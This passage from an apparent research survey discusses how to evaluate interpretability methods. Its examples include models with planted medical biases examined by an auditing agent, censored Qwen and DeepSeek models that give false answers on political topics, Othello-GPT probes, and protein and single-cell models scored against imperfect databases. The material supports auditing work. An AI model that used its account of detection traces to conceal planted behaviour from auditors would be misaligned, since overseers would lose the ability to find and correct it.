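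A similar pattern appeared across 19 of the *Lottery* models. The logit lens did better on models with more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76) and more natural reasoning (0.58). This complicates the worry that planted behaviours are too easy to find. Training can help a tool by leaving an artificial trace, but it can also hinder the tool by damaging the model, so subtracting a fixed amount from a benchmark score can't correct it.

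Wang and colleagues then built their own models, in which a patient's age, sex or race biases the answers to medical exam questions. Training on pairs of better and worse answers preserved medical knowledge better than training on the biased answers alone, and averaging the weights with the original model's preserved even more. Mixing general conversations into the training data made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models copied the formatting of the added data. In one set, bullet lists appeared in 11.1 per cent of reasoning samples, compared with 1.5 per cent for the original model.

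An auditing agent then examined 163 of these models. For the race bias, the Jacobian lens tended to find more relevant words in models with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). For the sex bias, it tended to find fewer in models that were better at conversation (−0.40). The checks evidently have some predictive value, but the direction depends on the behaviour, so they can't yet be used to predict how a new planted model will bias a test. The evidence is also weaker than the number of models suggests, because they share only three biases and many differ only in training settings.

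A simpler measure, how often a model mentioned the bias in its own written reasoning, predicted the agent's success without interpretability tools much better, with a correlation of 0.79. Anyone testing a tool that reads activations should therefore first find out how much an auditor learns by reading the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and that developers could optimise for the proposed scores without making models more realistic. The original model is also an imperfect standard, because a chatbot that picked up a bias during months of commercial training would differ from its earlier versions in many ways. A model with a planted habit may therefore be unnatural if it matches its original in everything else.

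### Censored models as a comparison

Some models released for general use withhold facts that can be checked independently. Chinese developers train their models not to discuss certain political subjects, and these models can serve as a test that no interpretability researcher designed. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, these models often refuse or give false answers, but they occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have at least some of the knowledge.

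The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that one of the models answered least accurately, 10 for tuning methods and 90 for testing. For reference data, they asked GPT-4.1 mini, a model without this censorship, each question 20 times. They kept facts that appeared in at least three answers and that a different company's model confirmed, which left more than 1,500.

Several methods made the censored models' answers more truthful, including giving them examples of truthful answers to other questions and training them further on honest answers about unrelated subjects. The strongest methods also worked on much larger censored models, such as DeepSeek-R1, but none removed every false answer. The censored models were also good at classifying their own answers as true or false, almost matching an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements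 did about as well with less computation. This is encouraging for probes because interpretability researchers had not trained the models to give false answers, so the probes could not have relied on traces accidentally left by such training.

But outside researchers know less about a censored model than about one in which they planted a behaviour themselves, because the developers haven't published a list of what they trained the model to withhold. If a fact never appears in any answer, the model may be suppressing it or may never have learned it. The reference facts come from another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so a true statement that it left out earns no credit. The results also depend on the choice of questions. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered falsely to ones that they always refused. They expect that a method for removing refusals would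 have done far better than the other methods on questions that were always refused.

The models' written reasoning can give more direct evidence of suppressed knowledge. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics, almost all in Chinese, and collected both its reasoning and its final answers. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model had the information in that instance and left it out.

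Censored models cover only a narrow kind of behaviour, which their developers trained in deliberately, so they can't represent every accidental fault. They are most useful as a second test. If a tool succeeds on models with planted behaviours but fails on censored ones, it may have been relying on traces left by the planting.

### What the maker of a test set should report

Szablewski and colleagues ask for matched behaviour rates as a minimum standard, and Wang and colleagues for checks on abilities and naturalness. The other experiments add several more requirements. At a minimum, the maker should publish:

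- the intended behaviour and its trigger, worded precisely enough for two people to mark an auditor's answer in the same way;
- how often each model shows the behaviour on new prompts, with margins of error, and the same figures for prompts without the trigger and for the original model;
- how often an auditor finds the behaviour just by talking to the model and reading its reasoning;
- what else changed from the original, at least in knowledge, conversation, style and activations;
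- separate results for each training method and base model, since an average can hide a tool that works on only one kind;
- the false-alarm rate on clean models that went through similar training on harmless data, because an auditor might otherwise succeed by noticing that someone had retrained the model;
- what the auditor had access to, especially the training data and the original model;
- which of the models the tools' developers had already used.

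## Models of games, proteins and cells, where outside records exist

Researchers can train a model on games or biological data in the ordinary way and check a probe or a sparse autoencoder against a very large number of known facts, without having to plant a behaviour and document it themselves. A short program can work out where every piece stands after any list of chess moves, and biologists have spent decades recording which parts of proteins bind to metals.

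As with the Eiffel Tower, however, a record of the world doesn't show how a network reaches its answers. The network may store a knight's position without using it to predict the next move, or it may predict well by a method unlike anything in the game or the cell. Games show most clearly what further evidence researchers need, because a computed board position has no gaps or errors.

### Reading the board in Othello-GPT

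In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip many discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022, *Emergent World Representations*) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Othello-GPT has 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. It received only the names of the squares played, such as C4, and learned to predict the next one. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible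 first moves. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 per cent or more on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer. The untrained network is an important control because a powerful probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves. On that network, probes with one hidden layer still got about a quarter of the squares wrong, so most of the computation must have happened in Othello-GPT.

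Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the colour that goes with "mine" changes every turn. Let m be +1 for my disc and −1 for the opponent's, let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

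c = m × s

A linear probe can only add weighted activations. It can't multiply m by s, so it fails to find the colour even if the network stores both. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of colour, accuracy at the best layer rose from 75 to 99.6 per cent.

Both answer keys describe the board correctly, and a program can convert one into the other. But a researcher who tried only the first key with a linear probe would have missed a representation that the network had. With Othello, it took about a year for someone to try the second key. In biology, nobody can list all the ways of describing a cell, so a failed probe is even weaker evidence that a network lacks some piece of information.

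*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can recover the board state even from an Othello-GPT with one layer. This makes Othello attractive for developing methods, since researchers can run every intervention they can think of on a network that small.

### Changing the board

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues altered it. They picked one square and adjusted the activations x until the probe reported a different disc there:

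x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's error measured against the altered board, and α is the step size. They made the change at several successive layers, because a change at a single layer leaves later layers with information about the original board.

They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If N moves were legal, they took the network's N most likely predictions and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. When they repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards never appeared in training, so the network could not have memorised which moves follow them.

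Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single fixed vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one left 0.02. They also traced part of how the network builds the board. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares players have used, and after this step a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's.

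The interventions are much better evidence than the probes, but they do not show that the network predicts moves only from its representation of the board. For each position, Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were correct with the earliest layer at which the legal moves were correct. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often came first. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a network can predict them with a rough rule that doesn't need the whole board. Yet altering the represented board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network may well use both the board and a rough rule. Every intervention supports the account that Othello-GPT first completes the board and then reads off the legal moves, but that account is a simplification.

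### Scoring sparse autoencoders against the board

Researchers can list some of the features that a sparse autoencoder should find in a model trained on a board game, but no such list exists for a language model. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on each of two models, Othello-GPT and a chess model with the same architecture. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games, and 99.8 per cent of the moves it predicts are legal.

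Their list has a property for every combination of piece and square, such as "a white knight is on f3". That gives 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 properties for chess and 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 for Othello. They added further chess properties that matter for strategy, such as whether a piece is pinned. Each autoencoder feature then becomes a yes-or-no test for a property, with "yes" meaning that the feature is active above some fraction t of its maximum. Their coverage score is

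Coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max F₁(feature i above threshold t; property g)

G is the list of properties, the sum runs over them, and the maximum picks the best feature and threshold for each. F₁ combines precision P, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of true cases found:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

In an invented example, White has a knight on f3 in 400 positions. A feature is active in 100 positions, 96 of which have that knight. Its precision is 0.96, but its recall is only 96/400 = 0.24, so its F₁ is 0.38. If no other feature does better, the property "White has a knight on f3" adds little to the coverage score.

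The low score may underrate the dictionary, which could have split the property into several features. Suppose three more features are just as precise and each detects the knight in a different set of positions. Together, the four features make 400 positive predictions, of which 384 are correct, for an F₁ of 0.96. Karvonen and colleagues therefore use a second score, board reconstruction. They find the features that are at least 95 per cent precise for some property on 1,000 games, predict the whole board from those features on another 1,000, and average F₁ over the boards. A dictionary can score badly on coverage and well on reconstruction, so a developer who reports only one should say which.

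Coverage scores also need a control for chance matches, because when a dictionary has thousands of entries and the score takes the best one for each property, some will match by accident. In a post about the same work, *evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models*, dictionaries trained on the real networks score substantially better than dictionaries trained on networks with random weights. The post also reports a comparison made after the paper's submission, in which Othello-GPT's own MLP activations, scored without an autoencoder, did surprisingly well. Part of a good coverage score for Othello may therefore come from neurons that already track the board, so a fair test of an autoencoder has to show what it adds to them.

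Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on which properties researchers thought to list. A dictionary would get no credit for finding a useful property that nobody had listed. The scores also depend on how the properties are worded. A perfect feature for "my disc is on d3" is a poor test for "a black disc is on d3", since the two agree only when Black is to move. In 2024 Robert Huben and colleagues reported finding only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT with sparse autoencoders. This result is discouraging, but it doesn't show on its own whether the dictionary was bad or the list divided up the board differently from the network.

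### Accurate predictions from a different mechanism

The rules of Othello are the same on every square, so a programmer would write one procedure and apply it everywhere, but the network appears to work differently. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe a neuron found earlier by Lin and colleagues that responds to a particular trapping move and updates the network's record of the discs to be flipped. Lin and colleagues called their post "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits a decision tree to each MLP neuron to express its behaviour as a logical statement about the board, and finds neurons for the trapping rule concentrated in layers 5 and 6. The official rules are therefore the wrong standard for scoring a circuit-finding method on this network, because a correct description of it would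 list many special cases.

How well Othello-GPT follows the rules also depends on its training data. Li and colleagues trained a second version on championship games, and Vafa and colleagues later examined it. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of that work, this version predicts a move after one sequence of play but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. If someone replaces even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produces are invalid. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that a network can have near-perfect legality and board decoding and still rely on memorised patterns. That goes a little too far for this network, because in the original experiments its top move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time and the best probe got 9.4 per cent of squares wrong. It was also trained on only about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million for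 the other version. The differences between the two versions are a good reason to name the exact weights and data when reporting a result on "Othello-GPT".

Even the better version puts some probability on illegal moves. Cao and colleagues found that the total rises during the game to 7.1 per cent at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01 per cent error rate because that rate counts only the top prediction. They also tried to detect illegal moves in a game, without training on labelled examples, by measuring how far the activations shift from one turn to the next. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 with the best of eight types of sparse autoencoder. The second figure may be slightly too high because they chose the best type by that same score.

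Planetary motion is a more extreme case. Vafa and colleagues trained models on simulated orbits that follow Newton's laws. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) reports that the models predicted the orbits accurately but failed to generalise to related physics tasks, which suggests that they had not learned the laws. Serre and Pavlick compare the models to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict planets' positions quite well, even though the theory behind them was false.

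Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, conclude from such cases that people learn about the model from interpretability, and only sometimes about the world. They think researchers who want scientific explanations should change how models learn so that reusable mechanisms form during training, because no method can extract a mechanism that isn't there. The orbit models are useful as they are for developing interpretability methods, because they offer a clearer test for false positives than most systems do. Newton's laws are true of the planets, but a method that "finds" them in a network that predicts by other means has failed.

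### Six levels of result

Biologists can ask more of a network than Othello players can, because they would like to learn something new from it. Kendiukhov's list of open problems sorts results on biological models into six levels of ambition. The table applies these levels to an invented claim that a feature of a protein model detects zinc-binding sites.

| Level of result | Evidence needed for the zinc feature |
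|---|---|
| Researchers can decode a biological property from the model | A probe finds zinc-binding sites in proteins unrelated to those used to train it, and does worse on a network with random weights |
| An internal feature has a coherent biological interpretation | The feature is active at most known zinc sites and few other places, and people who haven't seen the label agree on what it marks |
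| The feature adds information beyond simple baselines and known confounders | It beats a plain search for the amino acids that usually hold zinc, cysteine and histidine |
| Intervening on it changes the model's computation | Ablating it makes the model worse at predicting hidden amino acids at zinc sites, while ablating equally active features does not |
| The result transfers to other data, models or species, or becomes a standalone tool | The same kind of feature appears in a separately trained model, or the detector works without the model |
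| It predicts an unknown biological fact that later experiments confirm | A laboratory tests a protein that nobody knew to bind zinc, and it does |

Kendiukhov thinks most of the difficult work begins between the third level and the fifth. A feature can meet a higher level without meeting all the lower ones, and only the fourth level is purely about how the model computes. A feature the model never uses could still lead a laboratory to a new zinc-binding protein, and a feature essential to the model could correspond to nothing in biology. Researchers should therefore state every level they have shown, not just the highest.

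Othello-GPT's representation of the board passes the tests for decoding, interpretation and intervention, and does better than that of an untrained network. It can't reach the last level because the rules of Othello are already known. Those known rules also make the game a safe choice for developing a method before using it on proteins.

### Proteins and the tree of life

Several kinds of biological record correspond to the computed board. Protein databases list the functions of particular sites, and structural databases give the positions of a protein's atoms. Evolutionary trees show how closely species are related. In perturbation experiments, biologists switch a gene off or turn it up and measure which other genes respond. Cell lineages show which cell types develop from which others. All of these records are less complete than a board position, and some contain errors.

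Protein models predict hidden amino acids in a sequence much as language models predict words. InterPLM is the best-known attempt to match their features to a database. It trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a protein model from Meta, and recovered features that people can interpret as established concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs. Posner and colleagues count this and similar work among the successes of interpretability in science.

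The matching works much like the coverage score for chess. A researcher treats each feature as a yes-or-no test, runs it on annotated proteins, and looks for the annotation it fits best. As with chess, comparing a large dictionary with a long list of annotations will produce some good matches by chance. Proteins add another problem, because some binding sites have such a recognisable sequence that a short text search finds them, and a feature that only repeats the search is little evidence of what the model has learned. A good match puts a feature on the second of Kendiukhov's levels, and researchers need a simpler detector for comparison and an intervention to move it higher.

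For evolution, the outside record is the tree of life. To compare a DNA model with it, researchers give the model sequences from many species, average the activations for each species, and check whether species whose averages are close together are also close relatives. Kendiukhov describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, found this pattern in the DNA model Evo 2, whose activations lie on a compact curved surface that corresponds to the tree.

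This result is attractive because nobody gave Evo 2 the tree. But related species have similar DNA, so almost any summary of their sequences will place them somewhat near each other. A better test compares the network's distances with those from a crude summary, such as the frequency of every four-letter string of DNA. If the network's distances fit the tree much better, it has learned something beyond surface similarity between sequences. To test whether the network uses this arrangement to predict DNA, a researcher could move one species' activations towards another branch and see whether the predictions come to resemble that branch's DNA, as Li and colleagues did with discs.

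### An algorithm for blood cells taken from scGPT

The blood-cell study described earlier, which Kendiukhov published in March 2026, aims for a standalone tool. He built it in three steps:

1. He averaged the weight matrices of attention heads in scGPT's early, middle and late layers. He multiplied a cell's activity values for 1,200 genes by each average and kept the differences between early and middle and between middle and late. This step involves no training.
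2. He trained a small adaptor to reduce these 2,400 numbers to ten, so that distances between cells match the number of developmental steps between their types.
3. He trained a simple readout for each task, such as telling two kinds of T cell apart.

An automated search had led him to blood development. An AI system tried dozens of ideas about what the weights might encode until one passed a fixed set of tests. With so many attempts, one might pass by luck, so the checks on other data are essential. The tool passed on a large set of cells from the same atlas and on a separate collection from several donors. It failed on a small lung dataset, where it hardly transferred to branches of development that it had not trained on. The large set excluded cells already used, but not other cells from the same donors, so some donors may appear in both the earlier data and the large set.

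The correlations reported earlier, 0.439 for the tool and 0.331 for the runner-up, come from 88 splits of the donors into training and test groups. The splits reuse only 15 test donors, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The correlations also ignore sign, which hides how often the tool put development in reverse order. With signs included, the tool's average correlation is 0.249, and it got the direction right in 71 per cent of cases. It still did better than every rival, as their signed averages were all close to zero or below.

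It is less clear that scGPT is responsible for the result. The winning adaptor was trained on individual cells, and that training included classifying their stages. A version with the same scGPT weights but an adaptor trained on averages of cells scored 0.235, below every rival, so the weights alone evidently don't produce the result. A convincing control would train the same adaptor in the same way on raw gene activity, or on random matrices in place of scGPT's.

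Kendiukhov ran a similar comparison for classifying cells, with mixed results. A small network trained directly on gene activity was better at identifying stages (accuracy of about 0.50 against 0.47), while the tool was better at separating two kinds of T cell (area under the curve of 0.856 against 0.828). The tool also did better on six of eight measures than a larger classifier trained on scGPT's ordinary outputs, and ran about 34 times faster. One attention head out of 96 was enough to maintain the tool's performance on these tasks, which should make the result easier for others to check.

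None of this shows that scGPT orders cells by development when it makes its own predictions. Subtracting averaged weight matrices isn't a step in scGPT's computation, and the study's interventions change the tool's ten numbers, not scGPT itself. So the result may reach the fifth of Kendiukhov's levels without having passed the fourth. It has not yet been replicated, and his list of open problems includes having other people repeat it with independently processed data, other versions of scGPT, other models and stricter separation of donors.

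### Attention and gene regulation

Biologists hoped single-cell models would provide something more valuable, a map of which genes control which. In February 2026, a month before the blood-cell study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested whether attention in scGPT and Geneformer provides such a map and found little support for the idea. Attention had seemed promising because it assigns a weight to every pair of genes.

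The main test used an experiment in which biologists turned down genes one at a time in K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells. For each of 280 such genes, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 others by how strongly Geneformer's attention linked them to it, then checked whether the genes that changed in the experiment ranked high. The area under the curve was 0.704. Ranking by correlation, which measures how closely two genes' activity rises and falls together, gave 0.703.

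He then ranked the genes by how much their activity varies between cells. This ranking is the same whichever gene the biologists turned down, so it contains no information about which genes control which others, yet it scored 0.881. Genes with variable activity tend to respond to almost any disturbance, so a method can do well on this test by finding them. When he combined three such simple measures, the score was 0.895, and adding attention lowered it by 0.0004. The data included nearly 560,000 pairs of genes, so a useful contribution from attention would have been hard to miss.

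Without the simple baseline, 0.704 would have looked like moderate success. The attention map also agreed with a published database of gene regulation, but most of that agreement disappeared when Kendiukhov removed what the genes' general activity could predict. The attention map's area under the curve fell from 0.66 to 0.54, while the area for correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.62.

The paper's title also says that attention captures co-expression, the tendency of genes to be active together, but the evidence for this is weaker. Two rankings can score the same while picking out different genes. In retinal cells, a second cell type, attention clearly beat correlation, scoring 0.748 to 0.658 at one layer. Attention did worse than correlation in a different experiment on K562 cells that increased gene activity. Variability alone beat attention in both K562 and retinal cells, scoring 0.866 in the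 retinal cells. It is safer to say that nobody has shown that attention provides information about regulation beyond what simpler statistics provide.

In the study's ablations, mentioned earlier, the heads that best matched the regulation database seemed to matter less than others. Removing the 50 best-matching of Geneformer's 324 heads lowered the score only from 0.704 to 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov checked that the ablations changed the network's activations.

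This experiment may be flawed, though. The starting score of 0.704 came from the attention weights of layer 13. Removing every head in layer 14, or the MLP blocks of layers 13 to 15, left the score exactly the same, as one would expect, because those components come after layer 13's attention and cannot affect it. The agreement with the database is concentrated in late layers, while the random heads come from all layers, including early ones that do feed into layer 13. Removing the random heads may therefore have lowered the score more simply because of their position. Someone could test this by ablating both groups, matched by layer, and measuring how well Geneformer itself predicts the activity of hidden genes.

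The negative result on regulation is compatible with the blood-cell study because the two examine different things. The negative result concerns which genes attention links, while the blood-cell study uses the weights that transform the information attention passes on. The studies also use different biological records, and a model can separate young cells from mature ones without encoding which gene switches on which. Regulation may also be hard to find outside attention. Kendiukhov cites his own study of sparse autoencoders on the same two models, which produced more than 107,000 features, many organised by known biological pathways. He found responses specific to the genes that a regulator controls for only 6.2 per cent of the regulators.

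## Handling reference data that are incomplete or wrong

An Othello board can be computed exactly from the moves, so if a probe's prediction doesn't match it, the probe is wrong. When a feature of a protein model doesn't match a protein database, the error could be in either one. A developer who always treats the database as correct will give a lower score to any method that finds something biologists haven't recorded yet.

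### How each fault changes a score

Suppose a researcher scores the imaginary feature for zinc binding against a database that labels only 70 per cent of the proteins that bind zinc (these figures are invented too). Correct findings on the unlabelled proteins would count as errors. A feature that is active on every zinc-binding protein and no others would have a measured precision of 0.70, and the researcher might conclude that nearly a third of its findings were false. Missing labels do less harm to recall. If the labelled proteins are a fair sample of all zinc-binding proteins, the share of them that the feature finds is a good estimate of the share it finds overall.

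False labels can make a worse feature score higher than a better one. Suppose the database labels 100 similar proteins as zinc-binding, but 30 of them have lost the amino acids that hold the metal. A crude feature that is active on all 100 gets an F₁ of 1. A better feature that is active only on the 70 real cases has a precision of 1 but a measured recall of 0.70, so its F₁ is 0.82.

Biologists study some proteins much more than others, so the share of true cases that are labelled varies within a single database. A feature that specialises in human proteins will tend to score higher than an equally accurate one for proteins from soil bacteria. Databases of gene regulation have a similar problem, because much-studied regulators accumulate many recorded targets. In Kendiukhov's evaluation of single-cell models, one ranking of gene pairs had an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 against such a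 database. A control that preserved only the number of targets per regulator scored 0.69. Guessing scores 0.5, so most of the ranking's apparent success came from differences in how many recorded targets each regulator has.

Agreement between a feature and the reference labels can also be circular. Software copied most of the labels in large protein databases from proteins with similar sequences, and nobody has tested those labels. Protein models are also good at recognising similar sequences, so a feature may agree with the labels because both depend on similarity, even where both are wrong. The circularity is more direct when the test labels also appear in the data used to train a model or probe.

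Stricter rules for accepting labels keep out false ones but leave more true cases unlabelled. In *Imperfect gold standard gene sets yield inaccurate evaluation of causal gene identification*, Wang, Wen and Morrison (2024) argue that the more confident people are in a list of disease-causing genes, the more causal genes they should expect among the unlisted ones. A researcher who switches to a hand-checked database may therefore see a method's measured precision fall even though the method hasn't changed.

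### Estimating the true precision

Researchers who know roughly how common each kind of error is can correct for it. Let P be the measured precision, f the share of labels that are false, and c the completeness, meaning the share of true cases that have a label. Then

true precision ≈ P(1 − f)/c

Suppose the zinc feature is active on 100 proteins and the database labels 60 of them as zinc-binding, so the measured precision is 0.60. If 5 per cent of those labels are false, 57 of the labelled proteins bind zinc. If the database labels 70 per cent of zinc-binding proteins, those 57 are 70 per cent of the zinc-binding proteins among the 100. The total is therefore 57/0.70, or about 81, and the corrected precision is about 0.81.

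Researchers can set limits on the number of true cases without knowing the completeness. At least 57 of the 100 proteins bind zinc, and at most 97 do, since all 40 unlabelled ones might. The correction gives a single estimate in this range, but the estimate is sensitive to the completeness, c. The precision would be 0.71 if the completeness were 80 per cent and 0.95 if it were 60 per cent. Below 57 per cent, the formula gives more than 100 true cases among 100 proteins, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

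If two methods find the same kinds of case, the correction doesn't change their order, because the formula divides both scores by the same c. The order can change if they find cases in groups that biologists have covered unequally. Suppose method A finds mostly human proteins and method B mostly bacterial ones, and none of the labels are false:

| Method | Measured precision | True cases with a label | Corrected precision |
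|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 90% | 0.78 |
| B | 0.45 | 50% | 0.90 |

A looks much better on the measured scores, but B makes fewer real errors.

These corrections assume that labels are missing at random within each group, so that a true case the method finds is as likely to have a label as any other true case in the group. But suppose B mostly finds bacterial proteins with an obvious zinc site, and biologists have labelled 75 per cent of those but only half of all zinc-binding bacterial proteins. B's true precision is then 0.45/0.75 = 0.60, which is lower than A's. B stays ahead only if fewer than about 58 per cent of the true cases it finds have labels. Nobody can calculate that percentage from the database, because it depends on the cases without labels.

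Labels are often not missing at random. Kumar and Lambert (2024), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, give the example of illness, where severe cases are more likely to be diagnosed. They warn that the usual methods then poorly estimate how many true cases remain unlabelled.

Wang, Wen and Morrison show by simulation that such a bias can reverse a ranking even when the reference list has no false entries. They gave each of 10,000 test genes two scores, one for evidence from changes to a protein and one for evidence from gene activity. The protein score predicted which genes were causal better than the activity score did, so a classifier that used only the protein score was more accurate than one that used only the activity score. But when causal genes with high activity scores were more likely to be on the reference list, the activity classifier appeared more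 accurate.

### Which scores survive missing labels

Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, derive corrections for four other common scores. One is balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on true cases and its accuracy on everything else. Let a be the share of unlabelled examples that are really true cases, and b the share of labelled examples that are. If labels are missing at random, then

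true balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (measured balanced accuracy − 1/2)/(b − a)

In one of their worked cases, half of the unlabelled examples are actually true cases and a quarter of the labelled ones are not, so b − a is 0.25. A classifier with a true balanced accuracy of 0.84 would then score only about 0.59. The error is large but affects every classifier in the same way, so their ranking stays the same.

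Researchers often use F₁ to match features to biological labels, but it is less robust to missing labels. The activation threshold that maximizes F₁ on incomplete labels generally doesn't maximize the true F₁. A developer who tunes each feature's threshold on the database may therefore choose the wrong threshold and then rank two features in the wrong order, even if labels are missing at random.

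Experts disagree about whether to correct such scores or abandon them. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) tested corrections on a range of datasets and found that the corrected scores were uniformly more accurate than the raw ones, which usually understated performance. It recommends reporting both. Wang, Wen and Morrison think researchers shouldn't compute F₁ or ROC curves from incomplete gene lists, because labelled cases differ from unlabelled ones in ways nobody can measure. They would still use the lists to estimate recall, but they prefer methods that supply their own error rates, checked in simulations.

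The objection is sound when the missing labels aren't random, and it applies to the corrections too. But a range of corrected scores can still help compare A and B. If A scores higher at every plausible level of completeness for each, missing labels probably don't explain the difference. If the order changes within that range, the database can't be used to choose between them.

### Measured errors in protein databases

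It is easier to show that a protein has a function than to show that it lacks one. Ramola and colleagues point out that nobody has tested a protein for every function, and that a failed test may only mean the temperature was wrong or a partner molecule was absent. Computer scientists call this an open-world setting, in which a missing record means "unknown", not "false". *Negative Example Selection for Protein Function Prediction* (Youngs, Penfold-Brown and colleagues, 2014) notes that annotation databases rarely record confirmed negatives.

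Even carefully curated reference data are incomplete. *EnzymeHunter*, which introduces a program for predicting what enzymes do, reports on nearly 280,000 curator-reviewed enzymes in UniProt, the most widely used database of protein functions. In April 2025, 16.5 per cent of them lacked a complete description of their function.

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how many labels were false. For 37 enzyme families whose functions biologists had established by experiment, they gathered 7,255 sequences that four databases assigned to those functions. They checked whether each sequence had the characteristics its assigned function requires. In Swiss-Prot, the hand-curated part of UniProt, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the other three databases, it averaged between 5 and 63 per cent, depending on the larger group the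 families belonged to. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80 per cent of the labels in at least one database were wrong.

These rates don't apply to proteins in general, because the 37 families belong to groups of related enzymes that carry out different reactions, which makes copying a label from a similar sequence especially risky. The kind of error is more informative than the rate, and in the database where Schnoes and colleagues classified the errors, 85 per cent were overpredictions, meaning that the label was more specific than the evidence supported. Developers can allow for this by scoring features against broad labels as well as exact ones. A feature that matches "binds a metal" but not "binds zinc" may conflict only with the least reliable part of the label.

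Errors also tend to persist. When Schnoes and colleagues later looked up 111 entries they had found to be wrong, 96 per cent still had the same label. The share of wrong labels among sequences newly added to one database also rose, from almost none in 1993 to about 40 per cent in 2005.

A more recent audit, *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (Rembeza and Engqvist, 2021), used laboratory tests to check the labels in a single class of enzyme, the S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases. Rembeza and Engqvist chose 122 of the class's 1,058 sequences, produced 65 of the proteins in soluble form, and tested whether these carried out the expected reaction. They infer from the results and from comparisons with known enzymes that at least 78 per cent of the class is mislabelled. The inference is strongest for proteins that lack the structural unit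 found in all known members of the class, and weaker for inactive proteins that have it, because some of these may have folded incorrectly.

*Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* later re-examined the class with a prediction program. The program failed to assign the expected label to 86 per cent of the sequences in the 2017 version of the database and 90 per cent of those in the 2019 version. This is consistent with the laboratory result, but a program's failure to assign a label doesn't prove the label wrong.

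The enzyme class that Rembeza and Engqvist studied also shows uneven annotation. Of its 17 characterised members, 14 came from eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but over 90 per cent of the sequences came from bacteria. A feature that responds only to the eukaryotic form could match those 14 and still miss most of the real bacterial members.

### Checking predictions one by one

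de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, reviewed 453 functions that a machine-learning program had predicted for poorly understood proteins in the bacterium *E. coli*. For 121 of the proteins, the prediction matched a recent version of UniProt exactly. An automatic evaluation would have counted these as successes, but 87 per cent of the matching labels were already in the version that supplied the program's training data.

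The reviewers judged 54 per cent of all the predictions inconsistent with existing evidence. For example, the program labelled twelve proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of bacterial sensor, although none of them resembles that family. Three other predictions were correct, but rescoring the program against UniProt could not have revealed this because they were missing from UniProt, even though the supporting evidence had already been published.

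The protein YciO carried out its predicted reaction in a test tube, but more than 10,000 times more slowly than the enzyme known to perform it. Experiments in living cells contradict the idea that YciO has that role. Researchers who verify labels therefore have to specify whether a label describes what a protein can do or what it normally does.

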